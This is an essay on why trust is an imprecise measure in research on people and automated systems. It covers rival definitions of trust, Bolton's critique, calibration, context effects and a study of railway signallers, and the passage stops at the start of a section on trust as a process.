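# Why trust is an imprecise measure in research on people and automated systems

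## How trust became a measure, and what its critics say is wrong with it

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work, roughly the expectation that it will help them when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would hurt them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have measured it since the 1980s, mostly by asking people such as plant operators, pilots and users of AI systems to rate how far they trust the machine. They use the score to explain or predict whether a person will use the machine, watch it closely or switch it off. Critics think the score is too imprecise for this. Matthew Bolton, an engineer at the University of Virginia and one of the most direct critics, argues that too many things affect a trust score at once, and that researchers cannot tell from the score which of them did.

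### Why engineers took up trust

Engineers began to study trust because people used machines badly in two opposite ways. Human-factors researchers call these misuse (relying on automation when one should not) and disuse (rejecting automation that works). *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, collected examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in charge even as it crashed the aircraft. Meanwhile, some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

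The quality of a machine cannot by itself explain how people use it. A good controller sat idle, and nobody challenged a broken navigation system for a whole day. Lee and See report that the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in writings from 1975 and 1984, proposed trust as part of the explanation. He argued that it might mediate between people and automation just as it does between one person and another. The idea suited complicated machinery especially well, because an operator who cannot fully understand a system, and has no written procedure for the situation, still has to decide whether to leave it running.

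Bonnie Muir took up the idea in the later 1980s. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), the main hypothesis of the early work was that the quality of the automation affects a supervisor's trust, which in turn affects when the supervisor intervenes. These researchers took their definitions from the social sciences. The sociologist Bernard Barber, for instance, had described trust as an "expectation of technically competent role performance". Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, point out that the most common definitions in automation research originally described trust between people.

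Experiments with simulated industrial plants followed. They suggested that trust comes in degrees, and that a passing error can reduce it even when the error does no lasting harm to the plant's operation. The best known are those in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). These are weaker evidence than their prominence suggests, because a replication published in 2021, also using a simulated pasteurising plant, produced data patterns inconsistent with the original ones.

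Within a few years of the first experiments, John Lee, working with Neville Moray, added a second variable: operators' self-confidence, or their belief in their own ability to run the process by hand. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments on how operators' self-confidence and their trust in automatic controllers related to their use of the controllers. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation. It added that these influences interact, and that people differ so much that use is difficult to predict.

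Lee and See defined trust using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless circumstances prevent it. They proposed that trust is the attitude in this sequence, and that it "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They also concluded from the studies they reviewed that researchers can measure trust consistently. Critics of trust scores find this second conclusion the hardest to accept.

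Researchers on AI then adopted both the definition and the practice of asking people about their trust, with mixed results. *What is trust in technology?*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an annotated bibliography on trust in AI that its author helped compile in 2019 for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The team found that most of the papers were in effect about unrelated problems that happened to share the word "trust". The debate continues in the July 2026 issue of *Ergonomics in Design*, which is devoted to trust in AI. In that issue, *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) objects that the search for a model of trust has produced lists of factors and proposals for designing trust into systems. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and would learn more by studying it in natural settings.

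### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "trust" for three different things. When a driver uses a navigation app, trustworthiness is a property of the app, measured by how often its routes are open and quick. Trust is the driver's attitude that the app will get her to the station on time, when she cannot check the traffic herself and will miss her train if the app is wrong. Reliance is her behavior in following the app's directions.

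How much a driver trusts a navigation app, how much she relies on it and how reliable it is often don't match. She may follow an app she thinks is poor when she is lost at night in a strange city and has nothing better, and ignore one she thinks is excellent on the way home through her own neighbourhood. The app's maps may also have gone out of date last week without yet affecting her opinion or her driving.

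Lee and See describe similar cases in the control room, where an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. They therefore do not define trust as behaviour. A researcher who treats use as trust will attribute to trust the effects of workload, self-confidence or how well the operator understands the situation.

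Not everybody has kept to the distinction. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, warns that people often confuse a user's trust with the measurable trustworthiness of the machine. Sheridan's own early list of seven attributes of trust straddles the line. Reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and the communication of intent describe the machine, while familiarity and dependence describe the user. The same 2019 paper also accepts the act of using the machine as one way to measure trust, where Lee and See would speak of reliance. (Rival definitions are a large subject of their own.)

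Researchers also often use the terms compliance and calibration. Compliance means acting on an alarm or a positive recommendation, as when the app warns of a closed road and the driver takes the detour. Calibration means the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well the system performs. Lee and See draw calibration as a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead to disuse. Lee and See use resolution to mean how finely trust follows capability. If a driver's trust barely changes when the app improves from very poor to excellent, it has poor resolution. A driver who trusts the app on motorways but not in the old town has trust with high functional specificity,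 meaning that it attaches to particular functions and not to the system as a whole.

A trust rating of five out of seven and a route accuracy of 90 per cent share no unit, so a researcher who wants to call someone overtrusting has to decide where to draw the graph's diagonal, the line on which trust matches accuracy. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a navigation app is right nine times in ten and the driver believes exactly that. If she always follows it, she will still go wrong on about one trip in ten. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, which takes more than an accurate overall opinion of the system.

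### What makes a measure sensitive, selective or diagnostic

A fever thermometer is sensitive to infection, because the reading goes up when the patient has one. It is not selective, since hard exercise also raises body temperature, and it is not diagnostic, since both influenza and an infected kidney can produce a reading of 39 degrees. People still use thermometers because a high reading is a reason to look further, and doctors have other tests for finding the cause.

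These three criteria came to the trust debate from research on mental workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a 1986 handbook chapter by O'Donnell and Eggemeier, set out five criteria for choosing a technique to measure workload. Three of the five are practical: whether the technique disturbs the task, what equipment and training it needs, and whether operators will accept it. The other two are sensitivity, which is the power to detect changes in workload, and diagnosticity.

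O'Donnell and Eggemeier used "diagnosticity" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean a technique's ability to show which mental resource is under load. They drew on a theory that people have several separate resources, for example one for perceiving and thinking and another for moving. A steering task might exhaust the capacity for movement but make few demands on perception. They judged subjective ratings to be low in diagnosticity, arguing that operators cannot tell their own resources apart. They still recommended ratings for screening, to find out whether an overload exists anywhere in a task, with more specific techniques to locate it afterwards.

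Selectivity is not among the five, but it appears with the other two in a later list, which *Evaluation of Subjective Mental Workload* (Rubio, Díaz and colleagues, 2004) credits to Eggemeier, Wilson, Kramer and Damos (1991). A selective index of mental workload responds only to differences in mental demand, not to changes in physical effort or emotional stress. The list gives "selectivity" and "validity" as two names for one requirement, which suggests that a lack of selectivity is a serious flaw. An unselective measure partly measures something else, which is a worse problem than the coarseness of an undiagnostic one.

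Rubio and colleagues also show how researchers test such properties. They gave 36 students a memory task with two or four letters to remember, a tracking task with a wide or narrow path to stay inside, and combinations of the two. Each student rated the workload on one of three questionnaires. On the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100, the average rating rose from 16.5 to 26.0 when the path narrowed. It rose only from 7.4 to 8.8 when the number of letters doubled, and this effect was not statistically significant. The Workload Profile, on which students rated eight kinds of mental demand separately, detected both changes. It was also clearly the best of the three at distinguishing tasks by the kind of demand they involved.

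Only twelve students used each questionnaire, so the study may have missed a real effect. The finding on diagnosticity is more interesting because it qualifies the 1986 conclusion. People can apparently report something about where a load comes from if they answer questions about each source in turn, so how diagnostic a rating is depends partly on which questions the researcher includes.

Under these criteria, a sensitive trust score changes when the driver's trust in the app changes. A selective one does not change merely because she has learned the roads, or because today's train matters more than yesterday's. A diagnostic one shows what produced a low score, such as bad routes or a confusing display. Lee and See conclude that researchers can measure trust consistently, but a consistent measure may still be neither selective nor diagnostic.

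### Bolton's charge

The University of Virginia's *Archived Research in the News* carries a short notice of Bolton's article, *Trust is Not a Virtue*. The notice describes the article as a challenge to the emphasis on fostering trust between people and machines, particularly machines that use AI. Part of Bolton's case is ethical and comes with proposals of its own. The part about measurement, as the university's statement on the article presents it, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

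1. Trust is hard to define.
2. Trust varies with context.
3. Researchers conflate trust with confidence and with perceived risk (how likely and how costly a person thinks a bad outcome is).
4. Therefore, a trust score is neither selective nor diagnostic.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The average trust rating for the navigation app might drop by a full point in the month after an update. The update may have made the routes worse, the drivers may have learned the city and become more confident in finding their own way, or a widely reported accident may have made them think harder about the consequences of a wrong turn. If learning the city or reading about the accident can lower the score while the drivers' trust in the app stays the same, the score is not selective. If the drop looks the same whatever its cause, the score is not diagnostic either, and the engineers do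 not know whether they have anything to repair.

The second premise, that trust varies with context, is weak evidence that the measure is imprecise. Body temperature also varies with context, and a thermometer that records a real change is still accurate. Lee and See argue that trust should change with the situation. If an app works well in dry weather and poorly in snow, a driver whose trust stays the same all winter will trust it too much in snow or too little in dry weather. Context does undermine the measure when it changes the score without changing the trust, or when researchers compare scores from two settings in which people understood the question differently.

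Measures of a poorly defined construct do not necessarily fail. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) concluded that general workload is not well defined psychometrically, although various individual measures of it may satisfy the conventional criteria. But without a definition of trust, researchers cannot judge whether a measure is selective, meaning that its score responds to trust alone.

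Bolton faces the same difficulty. The criticism that researchers confuse trust with confidence and perceived risk assumes that trust differs from both, which requires at least a rough definition of trust. A defender of trust measures could cite Lee and See's definition, which ties trust to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Under that definition, some response to risk may belong in a trust score.

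Bolton's conclusion also doesn't imply that trust scores are insensitive. All three premises could be true of a score that drops promptly whenever a machine gets worse. Such a score would still be useful for the kind of screening that O'Donnell and Eggemeier had in mind for workload ratings, as long as whoever uses it then looks for the cause by other means.

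## What the definitions of trust disagree about

Bolton's first premise is that trust is hard to define. Researchers have many definitions, but Sheridan, who reviewed them in 2019, found none that the field agrees on. Researchers disagree about what kind of thing trust is. Some treat it as an expectation, others as a willingness, an attitude or the act of using the machine.

### Expectation, willingness, attitude and behaviour

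Early automation researchers borrowed the expectation of competence from Barber, who also described an expectation of "fiduciary obligation and responsibility", meaning that the other party has a moral duty to put someone else's interests above its own. A skilled surgeon who recommends unnecessary operations meets only the first expectation.

The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), who studied close relationships, linked trust to the subjective probability that a person assigns to certain future events. In their account, the grounds for trust change as a relationship matures. People first find a partner predictable, later see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith in them. Muir's work on machines drew on both this account and Barber's. Sheridan lists six attributes of trust from Muir and Moray. Predictability, dependability and faith match the three stages, competence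 and responsibility match Barber's two expectations, and the sixth is reliability.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust inside organisations, defined trust as more than an expectation. In their definition, it is the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, and it must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Lee and See describe this as the most widely used definition, with 203 citations by April 2003. In Sheridan's quotation of it, "a machine" replaces the other party and the clause about monitoring is missing. The first change presupposes that people can trust machines, which philosophers still dispute.

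Lee and See themselves define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or an automated system. They took the word "attitude" from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who use it to mean an emotional evaluation of what one believes. For example, if someone believes that a system gets most doses right and is comfortable with it given that belief, the comfort is the attitude.

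A last group of definitions treats trust as what people do, or as the situation that results. Roderick Kramer (1999), for example, described trust as "a state of perceived vulnerability or risk" that comes from being unsure about the motives and actions of those one depends on. Sheridan's definition is between this group and the others. It describes trust as a person's propensity to accept vulnerability and unpredictability "and nevertheless to use that automation".

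### A nurse who doubts the system she must use

Suppose hospital rules require a nurse on a children's ward to take every infusion rate from an automated dosing system. She suspects that it sets the rate too high for the smallest patients. At night she has nobody to ask and no authority to overrule it, so she sets the pump to the rate on the screen and sits by the bed to monitor the child's breathing.

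| What trust is | Does the nurse trust the dosing system? |
|---|---|
| Expectation of competence (Barber) | No. She doubts that it gives the right dose. |
| Expectation of responsibility (Barber) | The question hardly applies, because the system has no duties. She may still trust the pharmacists who chose it. |
| Subjective probability (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna) | To a degree. If she thinks 19 doses in 20 are right, to a high degree. |
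| Willingness to be vulnerable (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) | No. She accepts the risk because of the rules, not because she expects a good dose. |
| Attitude (Lee and See) | Very little. |
| State of perceived vulnerability (Kramer) | Yes. She depends on the system and feels the risk. |
| Use of the system | Yes, every time. |

Some of these answers depend on a single clause. If a researcher drops the expectation from Mayer's definition and asks only whether the nurse is prepared to go ahead, the answer becomes yes. On the probability reading, she can put the system's chance of getting an infusion right at nineteen in twenty and still doubt it, because a ward running forty infusions a night would get about two of them wrong. On Kramer's definition, the more the nurse doubts the system, the more vulnerable she feels, so a score built on his wording could rise as a score built on Lee and See's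 fell.

The definitions disagree mostly because the nurse has no choice about using the system. If she freely chose to use a system she thought excellent, nearly every row of the table would have the same answer. An experiment in which volunteers freely choose between a machine and their own judgement may therefore produce similar results under several definitions. The definitions give different results when an employer, a lack of time or the absence of an alternative forces the decision, as often happens in ordinary work.

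### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See tried to bring order to the older accounts by asking what people base their trust on. Their answer, which builds on Lee's earlier work with Moray, has three parts:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, now and in the past, including how reliable and how capable it is.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals.
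- **Purpose** is why its designers developed it, and whether people are using it within the range the designers intended.

The nurse's doubt could come from any of these three sources. The system may have given a rate last week that a pharmacist had to halve. She may have learned that it calculates newborns' doses by scaling down adult doses by weight, which she thinks is wrong. Or she may have heard that the manufacturer built it for adult wards. Her attitude could be equally negative in all three cases, but the remedies would be, respectively, to repair the system, change its formula, or use it in a different ward.

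Lee and See fitted fourteen earlier accounts into this scheme. Mayer's three grounds for trusting someone (ability, integrity and benevolence) became performance, process and purpose, and so did the three stages of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. The fit is loose in places. Lee and See count predictability as part of performance in their text but list one author's "predictability" under process in their table. The match between benevolence and purpose is the most doubtful. Benevolence means wishing someone well, but a machine can serve exactly the purpose its designers intended without anybody wishing the user well, as a dosing system designed to sell more of an expensive drug would.

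Lee and See treat the three bases as grounds for trust, not as trust itself. They suggest that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one, a claim they take from research on trust between people. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a model that separates trust from its grounds more strictly. In this model, a machine gives off cues, the user forms perceptions of its performance, process and purpose, these perceptions lead to attitudes, and the attitudes lead to behaviour. Trust is only one of the attitudes that can affect what the user does. Under this model, a nurse who agrees that the system is reliable has reported a perception, so a researcher would need to ask about her trust separately.

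### Trusting and merely relying

Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, a distinction missing from all the engineering definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. They usually start from Annette Baier's 1986 remark that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". People who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed them. One can also merely rely on a person. The citizens of Königsberg supposedly told the time by Immanuel Kant's daily walk, but he would not have betrayed them by skipping it.

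Theorists disagree about what extra factor separates trust from reliance. Baier thought that a person who trusts relies on the other's goodwill. Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster also relies on the victim's goodwill, without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley argued instead that to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment they have. Other theorists require no extra factor and hold that people trust whenever they judge the risk of relying on someone to be low. Critics answer that this view erases the difference between trust and reliance.

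The same criticism applies to much of human factors research. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel argues that Lee and See's definition, and the research behind it, does not clearly separate trust from what he calls strategic reliance. This is relying on something for purely practical reasons, without thinking that the other party ought to take that reliance into account or owes anyone anything. A driver who crosses a bridge relies on it to hold, and Nickel doubts that calling this "trust" explains anything more. By Baier's test, the nurse relies on the dosing system without trusting it. If the manufacturer knew about the overdoses and kept quiet, she could rightly feel betrayed by the manufacturer, but not by the system.

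Baier's test is less strict than people usually assume. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature has ignored the words "or at least let down". These words matter because an object can plausibly let someone down. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, gives the example of a violinist whose bow fails during a concert. The violinist feels something stronger than disappointment, though probably weaker than betrayal. Viehoff suggests that all failures of trust involve the sudden reversal of an expectation, and machines can certainly cause that.

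### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Several writers think it is a mistake to apply the idea of trust to AI at all. In a 2019 article on medical AI, DeCamp and Tilburt wrote that "applying trust to AI is a category error". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces such objections to decades of philosophical analysis in which trust involves something human. Mark Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI may deceive people about what it can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it.

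Chen (2021) distinguishes four kinds of sceptics about trust in AI: those who think people only rely on AI rather than trust it, those who object that it has no intentions, those who regard technology as neutral in value, and those who think distrust should be the default. The last position is hard to reconcile with the first, because a machine that is the wrong kind of thing to trust is also the wrong kind of thing to distrust.

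Nickel considers four explanations of why engineers speak of trust in automation. They may be using the word casually. They may mean trust in the engineers who built the machine. They may be responding to human-like faces, voices and manners, which designers add to invite trust. Or the machine may be complicated enough for people to judge it by some of the standards they apply to a speaker, such as whether it understood the question and drew a correct inference. Nickel rejects the first explanation and finds the second and third each insufficient on its own, but concludes that the last three together make it plausible that people can have a distinctive attitude of trust towards complex automation. This defends the concept, but gives no reason to think that a typical trust score measures that attitude rather than just an estimate of how well the machine works.

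Viehoff instead uses conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which concept it would be best for people to have, rather than the traditional question of what a word already means. He sets four tests for a concept of trust: it should separate trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, account for how they feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He then compares accounts that restrict trust to beings with intentions and motives with accounts that extend it to objects.

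Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the best developed account of the second kind. In Nguyen's sense, people trust something when they stop questioning whether it will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope no longer thinks about whether it will hold. This definition separates trust from reliance without mentioning goodwill, since a climber can also rely on a rope while checking it at every ledge.

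Viehoff finds that neither family of accounts is clearly better, as long as everyone knows which concept they are using. Problems arise when they don't, for instance when people call an AI system trustworthy and unconsciously credit it with good intentions. He still leans towards applying the concept to machines, because people need to be able to distrust them. If a large company makes a system that is hard to understand and that people more or less have to use, they may not be able to simply stop relying on it.

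The nurse relies on the system but cannot stop questioning it, and the two families of definitions describe her differently. For Hawley, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and to choose not to rely on them to meet it. By this definition the nurse does not distrust the system, because she relies on it, which seems wrong. For Nguyen she does distrust it, because she cannot stop questioning it. Viehoff allows for this kind of distrustful reliance, in which a person with no better alternative keeps checking. He admits that the wider effects of changing the concept are hard to predict. A more immediate drawback for people who measure trust is that, unless everybody adopts the improved concept, it becomes one more definition among many. Nguyen's would also require a new kind of measure that records how often people check.

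### How often current papers define trust

In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) searched 2,670 papers published between 2022 and 2024 in five leading software-engineering conferences and journals. Of the 58 papers that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three defined it, and one used an established model of trust, that of Lee and See.

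Those numbers exaggerate the problem, because a paper can mention trust in its abstract without studying it, and some of the 58 have nothing to do with AI assistants. One of the three definitions, "the unyielding belief that the person is truthful and reliable", is about people who contribute code to open-source projects. Still, neighbouring fields did better in a second, smaller search by the same team. In information systems, 20 of 24 papers built on an existing model of trust, and in human-computer interaction 13 of 24 did. Of 13 software-engineering papers, only one cited Mayer's definition and built on a related model.

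Some software researchers measure acceptance instead of a defined concept of trust. Baltes and colleagues point to papers with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that treat trust as adoption of the tool or, more narrowly, as the share of an assistant's suggestions that programmers accept. Treating trust as behaviour raises the same difficulty as the nurse example, because many developers doubt the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway. Some accept a suggestion because they expect automated tests and human reviewers to catch any mistake, which Baltes and colleagues call "trust laundering". In those cases, the acceptance rate partly reflects trust in those checks rather than in the assistant.

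The other review covers AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found 241 articles that used the word "trustworthiness", screened 235 and kept 43 that dealt with it in substance. They sorted the accounts of trustworthiness, rather than trust, into seven groups, which ranged from transparency and fairness to technical robustness and models borrowed from Mayer and from Lee and See. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and reliability in only three.

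Mehrotra and colleagues also report that the field conflates measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Researchers measured trustworthiness using ratings by users, which come closest to an attitude; agreement with the AI's answers, which is a behaviour; and accuracy statistics, the only one of the three that describes the machine. The three papers listed as using rating scales each used a different one. Thirty-four of the 43 papers included no explicit check that their approach measured what it was meant to measure.

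### From no agreed definition to an imprecise measure

Even if these counts prove Bolton's first premise, his conclusion does not immediately follow. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which Viehoff cites as an example of scientists choosing a concept for its power to explain. The new definition did not affect measurements of individual objects, such as Pluto's mass and orbit, but it did change a total across objects, reducing the number of planets from nine to eight.

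Measuring trust as an attitude can give a different result from measuring it as use, even among people who think and act the same way. Suppose two hospitals use the same dosing system, each employs 100 nurses who must follow it, and 30 nurses in each hospital think well of it. One research team asks nurses at the first hospital about their attitudes and reports that 30 per cent trust the system. Another team counts use at the second hospital and reports 100 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but their average, 65 per cent, describes neither hospital. A reviewer who compares them may look for a reason why nurses trust the system more at the second hospital, when their attitudes are the same. If the second hospital then makes the system optional and the 70 doubters stop using it, measured trust there drops from 100 to 30 per cent, although no nurse's opinion has changed.

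Reviewers can combine the results of earlier trust studies without a common definition of trust, provided the papers give enough detail to sort the studies by what the researchers measured and pool only those that match. Baltes and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that true secondary research on trust is impossible without a common definition. A single definition would not necessarily suit every field either. Nickel notes that economists study trust as a mechanism that produces cooperation, while developmental psychologists study it as a child's readiness to rely comfortably on a carer. Neither group has much reason to adopt the other's definition.

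The comparison with Pluto makes trust scores look better defined than they are. Pluto's mass is defined independently of what astronomers call a planet, but only the researcher's account of trust determines what a trust score measures. The field can manage without an agreed definition, as research on mental workload has, but each study therefore has to state its own and use a measure that matches it. A paper that quotes Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude and then reports acceptance rates, which measure behavior, fails to meet this requirement, as does a paper that gives no definition.

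What counts as an error in the score also depends on the definition of trust. If the nurse moves to a ward where a wrong dose is more dangerous, she may reasonably become less willing to be vulnerable, so a drop in a score based on Mayer's definition could be correct. But she has no reason to change her estimate of how likely the dose is to be correct, so the same drop would be an error in a score meant to measure that estimate.

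## How trust changes with context

Bolton's second premise is that trust varies with context. Few researchers would disagree, but "context" can mean who the person is, their situation, their experience with the system, or which thing they are asked about. Any of these can change a trust score, and each requires a different precaution.

### The person, the situation and past experience

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation and sorted their findings into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), which builds on their model, lists age, gender, culture and personality among the sources of dispositional trust. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, task difficulty and what is at stake, and on the person's passing states, such as mood.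 Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs.

A single trust rating can reflect both the situation and the person giving it. Pearson et al. (2016) tested 126 people who received advice from a human or an automated source. Trust in the automation fell as workload rose, and people with higher dispositional trust gave higher ratings to both sources.

A person's disposition to trust also affects how they respond to experience, so researchers cannot simply subtract it from the score. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) found that people who were more inclined to trust automation lost more trust when it failed. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee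 and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

Situational and learned trust are also hard to separate. Driving through snow, for example, is a situation that also teaches the driver about the system. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) criticise Hoff and Bashir for not distinguishing the two clearly, and say that other researchers have used the terms interchangeably as a result. They prefer to separate the expectations that drivers bring to a system from the adjustments they make while using it. They also argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not by hours or kilometres. By this standard, someone who has driven 20,000 kilometres, all on dry motorways, has no experience of using the system in snow.

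### One driver on dry roads and in snow

Suppose a driver rates her trust in a lane-keeping system, which steers the car to keep it between the lane markings. She gives it 6 out of 7 on a dry motorway and 2 out of 7 when snow covers the markings. The study reports her average of 4, which doesn't show that her trust depends on the road conditions.

That figure doesn't describe her attitude on either road. It also makes her look the same as a driver who rates the system 4 in both conditions, although the second driver is more likely to leave it on when it can no longer detect the lane. If the system is good in the dry and poor in snow, the first driver's trust is well calibrated. A researcher who sees only the 4 might wrongly conclude that she trusts the system too little on dry roads and too much in snow.

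The average also depends on the weather during the study. The driver's mean rating is 5.2 over eight dry drives and two snowy ones, but 2.8 over two dry drives and eight snowy ones. A team that surveyed her in January and again in spring could report that her trust had risen by 2.4 points even though her opinion of the system in each kind of weather had not changed. An average can also hide a real change. If an update made the system better in snow and worse in the dry, so that she now rated it 4 in both, her mean over equal numbers of dry and snowy drives would still be 4.

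One remedy is to ask about trust in particular situations, as Holthausen (2020) did with the questionnaire in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*. People gave different scores after watching a video in which the automation nearly failed than after videos without a near failure. The results also suggested that situational trust is distinct from general trust in automation.

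Real drivers may distinguish less sharply between kinds of weather than the driver in the example. *VR Human-Centric Winter Lane Detection* used an adapted version of Holthausen's scale to test a lane-detection system in virtual reality. Trust averaged 3.9 out of 5, and participants rated the system favourably on both snowy and clear roads. *Information vs situation* describes another team's simulator experiment, in which missed alarms had a significant effect on trust but weather did not. Drivers may fail to adjust their trust to the weather, or the simulated system may have worked equally well in all conditions, giving them no reason to adjust it. A researcher needs data on the system's performance in each condition, as well as the trust ratings, to tell which explanation is right.

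### What exactly the driver trusts

A driver who is asked in a questionnaire how much she trusts "the system" has to decide what that means. She may trust the lane keeping but not the automatic parking, or trust both but suspect that the manufacturer hides its crash figures. Her trust in one is a poor guide to her trust in the others. In the research on people, Lee and See found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. They note that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether they feel that it supports them and treats them justly.

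The problem is worse for AI, because "AI" covers so many things. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, want researchers to ask "Trust which AI to do what?" instead of "Do people trust AI?" They cite a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half of whom said they were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than AI in human resources, so the overall figure has the same defect as the driver's 4. The reasons for trust differ too. In a study of 20 AI systems that Everett and colleagues describe, trust in Google Maps was more closely related to how well people thought it performed, while trust in autonomous killer drones was more closely related to how moral people thought the drones were.

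Some questionnaires ask about several objects at once. One that Everett and colleagues list includes both "I trust the system" and "The developers are trustworthy". If newspapers revealed that the car company had falsified its safety tests, the driver would presumably agree less with the second statement. A researcher who averaged the two answers would then report less trust in the system, even if the driver thought its steering was as good as before. Reporting the answers separately solves most of this problem, but not all of it, because a driver who cannot inspect the software has good reason to treat the company's honesty as evidence about the product.

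When people rate their trust in a large AI system, it may be unclear what counts as part of the system. Writing about military uses of AI in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne argue that AI is "not a unitary actor" but depends on relations between many components. A commander who reports low trust in a targeting system might doubt its sensors, its software or the people who supply its data. A system can also change while its name stays the same, as when a company puts a new model behind an existing chatbot, so ratings from before and after the change refer to different things.

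### Trust in a working railway

Most experiments on trust in automation use novices who have little time to get to know the system. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson instead studied experienced British railway signallers who worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets train routes according to the timetable and determines which train goes first when some are late. The signallers could override ARS, but it did not show them in advance which route it would set.

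The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men who had used ARS for at least five years. Each of the 24 observations lasted 90 minutes and took place at the same time of day, so signallers at the same workstation dealt with nearly identical traffic. Every five seconds, the observer recorded what the signaller was doing, for example monitoring the screens, intervening, or spending "quiet time" on something unrelated, such as reading a newspaper. The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. The last statement was "I trust ARS".

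Overall trust was neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted the system. The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performed well when services were disrupted. The overall rating does not show this difference, which is close to the driver's pattern of 6 and 2. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers may learn in which situations to trust ARS and take control in the rest.

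Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least, relative to colleagues at the same workstation. Those who intervened least gave higher ratings for overall trust, for understanding how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and for the information it gave about what it was going to do. They were also less likely to call it unpredictable. Laboratory studies have usually found that reliability and competence matter most to trust, but in this railway study the two groups differed on only one statement about reliability and on none of the three about competence.

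The finding about understanding is suggestive, but the evidence is thin because the comparison involved only 13 signallers. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, and about three of those 57 tests would reach the usual level of significance by chance. Nine did, so chance could explain some of the results but probably not all. Competence may also matter more than the comparison suggests. When everybody agrees that a system does well in normal running, their answers vary too little to distinguish groups. Answers vary much more in a laboratory, where the experimenter can deliberately make a system perform badly. The influences on trust that a study finds therefore depend partly on which ones vary in its setting.

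One signaller was observed on two days at the same workstation. Trains ran smoothly on both days, but he behaved very differently, especially in how much he intervened. He filled in the trust questionnaire only once, so nobody knows whether his trust had changed.

### Trust as a process

Research on trust between people has the same gap. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) criticized most of this research in *Models of Interpersonal Trust* for relying on "snapshot" studies, which measure trust at a single point in time and reveal little about how it develops.

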